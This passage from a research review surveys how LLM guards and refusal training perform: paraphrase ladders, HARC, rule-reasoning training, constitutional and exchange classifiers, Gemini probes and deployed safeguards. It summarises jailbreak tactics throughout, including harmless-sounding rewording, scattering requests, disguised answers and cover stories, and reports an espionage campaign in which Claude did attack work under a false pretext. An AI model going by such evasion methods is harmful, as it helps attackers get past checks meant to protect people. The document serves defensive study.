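| Ladders | Ladders and OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
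| Ladders | Ladders, some with alarming words, plus a penalty for drift | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training the guard on the original wording raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 42%, while training it on ladders built from the same requests raised the share to 98%. But the ladder-trained guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Every indirect request in its training data had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

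Karne removed this shortcut by rewriting 450 ordinary harmless prompts at the same three levels and labelling them safe. False alarms on harmless indirect requests fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests.

Training on harmful requests in their original wording also taught the guard to treat alarming words as evidence of harm, because those requests contained many such words and the harmless examples contained almost none. The share of XSTest that the guard flagged rose from almost zero to 13.7%.

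To reduce false alarms, Karne added 1,350 hard negatives, which were harmless prompts from OR-Bench, to the guard's training data. When that data also included ladders on both sides, the extra prompts reduced false alarms on XSTest by only about one point. The guard still caught 91% of the answered requests, but it lost its gains on the outside sets and caught fewer persuasive prompts than before any training. When trained with the extra prompts but no ladders, it caught only 4% of the answered requests.

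OR-Bench prompts tend to approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive attacks do. Because these prompts were all labelled "safe", the guard learned to discount that style even when the request was harmful. The harmful ladders seem to have protected it only against the kind of indirect wording they contained. Hard negatives did help the probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs, probably because each was paired with a harmful request on the same topic and in a similar style.

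Karne's last recipe adds a ladder of harmless requests that contain alarming words. It also penalises the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless examples:

loss = −log *p*(correct verdict) + KL(new verdicts, original verdicts)

The KL term measures how far the guard's verdict probabilities have moved from the original guard's, and only on harmless examples. This recipe halved false alarms on XSTest, but the share of persuasive prompts caught fell from 36% to 23%.

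The same approach worked on Llama Guard 3, with more false positives. Training on harmful ladders raised the share of answered requests it caught from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. With the last recipe, it caught 90% of answered requests and flagged 13% of XSTest prompts.

A lower threshold alone could not have produced these gains. With its threshold low enough to flag 10% of ordinary messages, the original Qwen3Guard still caught only 68% of the requests Gemma had answered. Training also changed the guard's internal harm reading. Before training, this reading was 0.72 standard deviations lower for indirect requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused. Training with ladders on both sides reduced the gap to 0.12, while training on the original wording widened it to 1.20. Some of the requests in this comparison came from the training data, so the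 gap might be larger on new ones.

The 89% probably overstates how well the guard would do on real traffic. Claude rewrote the test requests under the same instructions as the training requests, so the guard may partly have learned Claude's style of indirect wording. It caught only 55% of the prompts in the outside sets, although some of those are in ciphers it may not be able to read. Karne trained only guards, and the same data might not teach Gemma itself to refuse.

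The content of the example refusals matters when training the model that answers. *Refuse without Refusal* compares training on stock refusal sentences with training on only the reasons for refusing. In all four model families tested, models trained on reasons alone answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful, and still answered few harmful ones. Telling the models trained on stock refusals to think step by step did not close the gap. This supports the idea that a stock sentence teaches a model to refuse without teaching it which feature of the request matters.

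### Tying refusal to the harm signal

If a model recognises that a request is harmful but does not refuse it, better recognition may not help. Chua and colleagues therefore developed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which trains the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals appear together.

They measure the harmfulness signal, *p*(harm), at the last token of the request. It is the cosine between the model's activations and the harmfulness direction. The refusal signal, *p*(ref), is the cosine with the refusal direction, just before the reply. For each harmful prompt, the coupling loss is

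max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(ref))

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a prompt produces a harmfulness signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of only 0.1. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises either signal for being above zero.

Similar loss terms apply to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises the harm only after it starts writing. The full loss also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

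Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other methods on four kinds of jailbreak: two that reword the request, one that uses nested fiction, and CodeAttack. The table shows the average success rate of these attacks and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest refused |
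|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Imitating refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend also train a model by changing its activations. Circuit Breakers moves the activations for harmful inputs away from those of the original model, and RepBend shifts them along safety directions. RepBend stopped almost every attack on Qwen, but only by making the model refuse everything. Latent adversarial training, a related method, disturbs the activations during training to teach the model to stay safe when they are disturbed. Chua and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their comparison.

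HARC reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, so it did more than lower the threshold for refusing. It is less clear that HARC worked by coupling the model's harmfulness and refusal signals. The loss adds a separate term for each signal, and a model could satisfy both terms without making refusal depend on harm. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closer together in the trained layers, but that does not show that one now affects the other. A better test would add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts and check whether this triggers refusal more often than in the original model.

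The comparison with imitating refusals does not settle this. Both methods used the same data, but only HARC had the term that preserves replies to harmless prompts, and that term could explain much of the reduction in over-refusal.

The first term in the loss also trains recognition directly. One of the rewording attacks had lowered the harmfulness signal in the original Llama model. After training, the signal was high for this attack's prompts too, and its success rate fell from 47% to 6%. HARC therefore seems to have corrected some failures to recognise harm, as well as repairing the link between recognition and refusal.

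This training helped much less with requests recast as code. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts produce almost no signal along either direction, so the loss has little to strengthen. The success rate fell more on Llama-3.1-70B, from 69% to 24%. Adding preference training reduced it to 6% on the smaller Llama, but the model then also refused more harmless prompts.

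HARC was not tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

### Training models to reason over rules

A model could also learn to work out whether a request is harmful before answering. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version of this approach in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) and reported that it made OpenAI's o-series models more resistant to jailbreaks, reduced over-refusal and improved behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. But a model must first notice that a rule is relevant, and o3 did not notice this when given the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question.

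In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang later applied the method to six smaller models, training these students to imitate the safety reasoning of several teacher reasoning models. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students were also inconsistent. When one gave an unsafe reply, it often gave safe replies on more than half of eight attempts at the same prompt.

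Unsafe replies tended to have activations closer to those of the student before safety training. Choosing the reply with the least similar activations out of eight reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test set. It also lowered scores by 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a knowledge test. Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure over-refusal, which this selection might increase.

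Ri and colleagues did measure it when they tested six kinds of reasoning-based safety training on four open models. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples of reasoning that refers to written policies. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request. The table shows results for three of the models on deliberately difficult prompts, with *d′* calculated from the two refusal rates.

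| Model | Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | RAPO | 65.3% | 35.0% | 0.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | None | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | STAR-1 | 60.8% | 49.8% | 0.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | RAPO | 82.3% | 49.9% | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.8 |
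| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 28.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RAPO | 56.0% | 67.5% | −0.3 |

STAR-1 made Qwen and Olmo refuse far more harmful and harmless prompts without making them better at telling the two apart. It made GPT-OSS refuse fewer of both. Ri and colleagues conclude that such training mostly replaces harmful answers with over-refusal. RAPO is a partial exception because it made Qwen and Olmo better at telling harmful from harmless prompts, as measured by *d′*, although both then refused more than a third of the harmless ones. After RAPO, GPT-OSS refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

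Fu and colleagues found a similar drawback on easier prompts. STAR-1 and another method, SafePath, made a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat safer when it had to piece together a harmful aim. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath. Reasoning about written rules evidently does not rule out cue reading. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with STAR-1 refused a harmless instruction because it contained the word "weed". A model trained to assess the harm in the instruction itself did answer.

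*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains guard models to state the user's intent before judging harm, and reports better classification. In one version, a teacher model is given the human label and writes reasoning to justify it, so the guard may learn to produce plausible justifications as well as better judgments.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful readings of a request in its reasoning before answering. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the answer. Each reward applied only to the part it scored. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text instead, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts got worse.

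Their summary score combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. The model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when they rewarded only the answer's safety on harmful prompts. The score is a quadratic mean, so uneven results score slightly higher than even ones with the same average. A model with 100% on one measure and 80% on the other would score 0.906, while one with 90% on both would score 0.900. Even a model that refused everything could score 0.71, so a lead of 0.04 is hard to interpret without the two separate rates.

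### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training reduces the need for a yes-or-no decision about the request. The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety earns 0.18, while a limited answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer when the intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues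 think the extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's on biology prompts where a detailed answer could be dangerous: 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

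A model trained this way still needs to recognise harm to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal. OpenAI's rules require it to refuse to give even general information when a user states a clear intent to harm.

Wording still affects models' replies after this training. Uppaal and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe replies 0. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of their 20 models, at 0.56, but its best and worst scores across five paraphrases of the same ambiguous request differed by an average of 0.27. Among its safe replies alone, the difference was 0.08, so most of the variation came from paraphrases that changed its reply from safe to unsafe.

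### Training models to ask

When a request is ambiguous, the best reply may be a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, but rarely ask for clarification when answering them. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. The paper recommends training that rewards clarifying questions as well as accurate answers. It studies questions whose meaning is unclear, and a model might behave differently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

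In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations of a request and answer each one. They rewarded the models for covering all valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and penalised them for giving unnecessary alternatives when it was clear. This worked better than their comparison methods on conversational questions and on translating questions into formal queries. If the method were applied unchanged to a dual-use request, the model would give the harmful answer along with the harmless one.

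The grading instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) count a clarifying question as an appropriate reply to an ambiguous request. If a developer used that rule as a reward, a model could score perfectly by asking a question every time. The training would also need clear requests, with a penalty for unnecessary questions. One system prompt from Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly tells the model to ask only when the intent remains unclear, and otherwise to answer or refuse.

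The training would also need simulated users who reply, including malicious ones who lie. Otherwise, the model could learn to ask a question and then accept any explanation.

### What a convincing test needs

A test of whether recognition holds up should use styles of wording that the training data did not contain. The gap between Karne's results on his own test requests and on outside sets suggests that new requests in a familiar style are not enough. A better test would have different people or models write the training and test requests, and would leave whole styles, such as persuasion, out of training.

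The test should also cover languages absent from training. Karne's 647 requests were all in English, and probes trained in English can fail in low-resource languages. If a method needs a few examples in each new language, as the repair by Aziz and colleagues did for Llama, its results should be reported separately from those of methods that need none.

Harmless requests must vary in the same ways as the harmful ones. Karne's guard trained with ladders only for harmful requests flagged 0.7% of harmless requests in their original wording, which would have looked excellent if he had not tested indirect wording too. Native speakers should write the look-alike requests in other languages.

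Comparing methods at the same false-positive rate prevents one from appearing better just because it flags more. This is easy for a guard with an adjustable threshold, but harder for a model that only answers or refuses. One solution is to tighten the original model's system prompt until it refuses as many harmless requests as the retrained model. If the retrained model still refuses more harmful requests, the training has improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

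The harmless set must also be large. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to two or three prompts. The harmful set must be large too, since with 105 answered requests, the 95% interval around Karne's 89% runs from 83% to 94%.

A guard's score should depend on the requests that the model would answer. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 20. Guard A flags all 80 refused requests and 2 of the answered ones, so it catches 82%. Guard B flags 60 of the refused requests and 16 of the answered ones, so it catches 76%. Guard A scores higher, but it misses 18 of the requests that the model answers, while guard B misses only 4.

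If the training changes the answering model, researchers should first record which requests the original model answers, sampling several replies to each, and then test the retrained model on the same requests. They should also search for new wordings that the retrained model answers, because an attacker would look for those.

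## What deployed systems show

Developers of the most capable models use separate detectors, as well as the models' own refusals, to block requests or cut off replies. Some have published how these detectors perform on live traffic and against paid attackers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. The chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of household chemicals but restrict advice on purifying controlled ones. A language model without safety training writes permitted and restricted requests and replies, and the researchers vary them by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. One classifier learns to screen requests. Another scores the reply after every token, so it can stop the reply partway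 through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. Nine reports contained one that worked on more than six.

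The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. A later version, built for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The best-known results, resistance to thousands of hours of human attack and a low refusal rate, therefore come from different systems.

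Rewording harmful questions to sound harmless was one of the two most successful tactics against the prototype. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that left the harmful aim obvious. Karne found the same weakness in other guard models, although Sharma and colleagues think that many of the reworded questions succeeded because of lenient grading and drew much less useful answers.

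They also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of defences. A model without safety training gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers to 16% of them, and a model with ordinary safety training did so for 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier saw the same text as the model, so the text contained signs of harm that had not led the model to refuse. A low threshold for blocking can't fully explain the difference, because an improved version that refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic did even better on these prompts.

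### Reading the request and the reply together

A question about how two chemicals react could lead to a safety warning or to a production method. The question alone may not show which one the user will get, but the reply will. A reply can be hard to judge by itself too, such as when it uses code words that the user defined earlier. A classifier that reads both the request and the reply can use each to interpret the other.

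In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers had got past the earlier pair of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model disguise its answer. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then keeps checking the reply in light of that request. To save money, they later added a cheaper detector in front, so the expensive one runs only on suspicious exchanges.

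In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
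| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the last system is the safest is limited, because its rate is based on a single attack. If it were as weak as the first system, testers would have found 3.7 attacks on average in the same number of attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time. Bounty participants also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the third system, although experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

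The final system's probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout the exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the outcome depends on a weighted average of the two scores. In tests on an earlier model, averaging a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone at the same false-positive rate. The probe's errors were less similar to the classifier's than two classifiers' errors were to each other. Karne found no gain from pairing detectors, but he flagged a request if either detector flagged it, rather than averaging their scores.

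Checking the reply as it appears also addresses a failure that Chua and colleagues found, in which a model's harm signal returned partway through a harmful answer and the model kept writing. An outside detector can end the reply at that point, but it still can't tell an honest user from a criminal if both have the same exchange with the model.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, applying them only to the user's input. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

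| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations that resemble attacks | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
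| Attacks that emerge over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage barely affects the result in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring short stretch instead, which largely solves that problem.

The selected probe is still weak against rewording. It missed 9% of short attacks but 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful replies, so a monitor is needed for them. Gemini, used as a classifier, also missed more of the rewritten attacks than of the short ones, but only half as many as the probe did.

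Some of these misses reflect a choice about which errors to avoid. When setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic, but a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad. People who work in security therefore get more of the false alarms.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not from that deployment.

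### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign that the company's threat intelligence team identified and stopped. In Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own. The operators had presented the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm and divided it into small tasks.

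Claude could not have carried out these tasks without understanding them. On this account, it did not know that the targets had not agreed to be tested, which is what made the tasks criminal. Professional testers do much of the same work with permission. Dividing the work would also have left less evidence of its purpose in each task. The case is therefore closer to a request whose intent can't be determined from its text than to one whose meaning is hidden in a code.

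Alternatively, Claude may have recognised a risk but accepted the cover story as a reason to continue, as some of Yong and Bach's models did with excuses they had made up. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need Claude's reasoning or activations from those sessions, and a test of the same tasks without the cover story.

Attackers can keep trying different explanations until one works, and a report on a successful deception doesn't include the ones that failed. This could explain why the campaign seems to conflict with the finding by Campbell and colleagues that models refused students more often when the students mentioned their authorised role.

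Anthropic's investigators eventually recognised the campaign, which suggests that the activity as a whole revealed more than the separate tasks did. The company's account can't show how often Claude refused along the way or how many similar campaigns nobody noticed. A later Anthropic misuse report, from September 2026, covers dozens of tracked groups, but it too includes only those the company found.

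### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8 and those about biology go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice when this happens. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

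Switching models has different consequences from refusing, so the threshold for it should be different. Suppose answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing an honest user. Refusing then makes sense when the chance that a request is harmful is above 1%. If switching is only a fifth as bad for the honest user as a refusal and still prevents nine tenths of the harm, it makes sense above about 0.2%.

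Anthropic set a low threshold for blocking requests to Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers still block. For professional work such as testing a system by breaking into it, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifiers can't verify either, so the company expects them to block such work for everyone. A block therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers identified the user as malicious.

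Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a switch (The Hacker News, 2026). The figure includes justified switches, so it is not a false-positive rate. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one.

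Days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

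### Complaints from legitimate users

The Context (2026) reports a complaint from Matt Suiche, a security specialist, that asking Fable 5 to write secure code was enough to trigger the switch. He thought the filter "seems to be keyword based". Anthropic lists secure coding among the uses it does not intend to block, so this would be an error by its own standard.

Cue reading would explain Suiche's experience, but a classifier that judges meaning could also have produced it if its threshold were low enough. Hard negatives about security would help to distinguish the two explanations. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes other harmless prompts that Fable 5 refused, and quotes an update in which Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had been too stringent.

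Anthropic at first hid one safeguard, for requests about developing advanced language models, from users. They couldn't report its false alarms because they didn't know about them. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it. It called the decision to hide this one the wrong trade-off and made it visible.

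Biologists lost the most access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones precisely enough. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with rules rewritten to allow more harmless uses, which cut biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

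Fewer switches could mean that the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that its threshold is higher. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no detection rates before and after the change.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar improvement in the next version, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Part of this reduction had a different cause, Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That decision helps defenders, but it changed what the company permits, not how well its classifiers recognise harm.

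### Opening access to verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer weaker restrictions to users they have vetted. Anthropic gives approved users models with more permissive safeguards through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These models include Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1. The model's ability to recognise harm is presumably the same in both cases, but the evidence about the user differs. In its checks on Opus 5, Anthropic also considers signals about how far it can trust an account.

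OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels that require approval. As of late November 2026, OpenAI offered people with Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on some models, but reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra required Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved organisations. Approved users must also turn the setting on, and some safeguards remain. Users without approval get the standard safeguards. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, and that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests there.

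Verifying users also introduces errors. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says that individuals must pass a government ID check and, from September 2026, also log in with a hardware-backed passkey. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user says they completed the identity check but still failed verification. Neither company has published how many legitimate applicants it turns away or how many approved users misuse their access.

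### Unknown misses and selective disclosure

Live traffic avoids a weakness of laboratory tests, where researchers choose the requests and their wording. But nobody has labelled all the live requests as harmful or harmless, so the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests a system catches. If Cunningham and colleagues' final system flags 500 requests in a million, and 100 of the million are harmful, it could be catching 90 of those 100 or only 10.

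Checking a random sample of unflagged requests would do little to measure how many harmful ones the system misses, because a sample of 10,000 would contain at most about one harmful request on average. Outside testers could instead send known harmful requests to the live system in their own wording and count how many get through. This would measure misses for those wordings, but not for the ones real attackers use.

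Companies also decide which results to publish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the company's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, 2026). Bounties and government testing provide some outside evidence, but the public mostly learns of the results through the developer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical, the highest of five severity grades on a scale that Anthropic itself proposed. This finding does not show how many less severe jailbreaks testers found.
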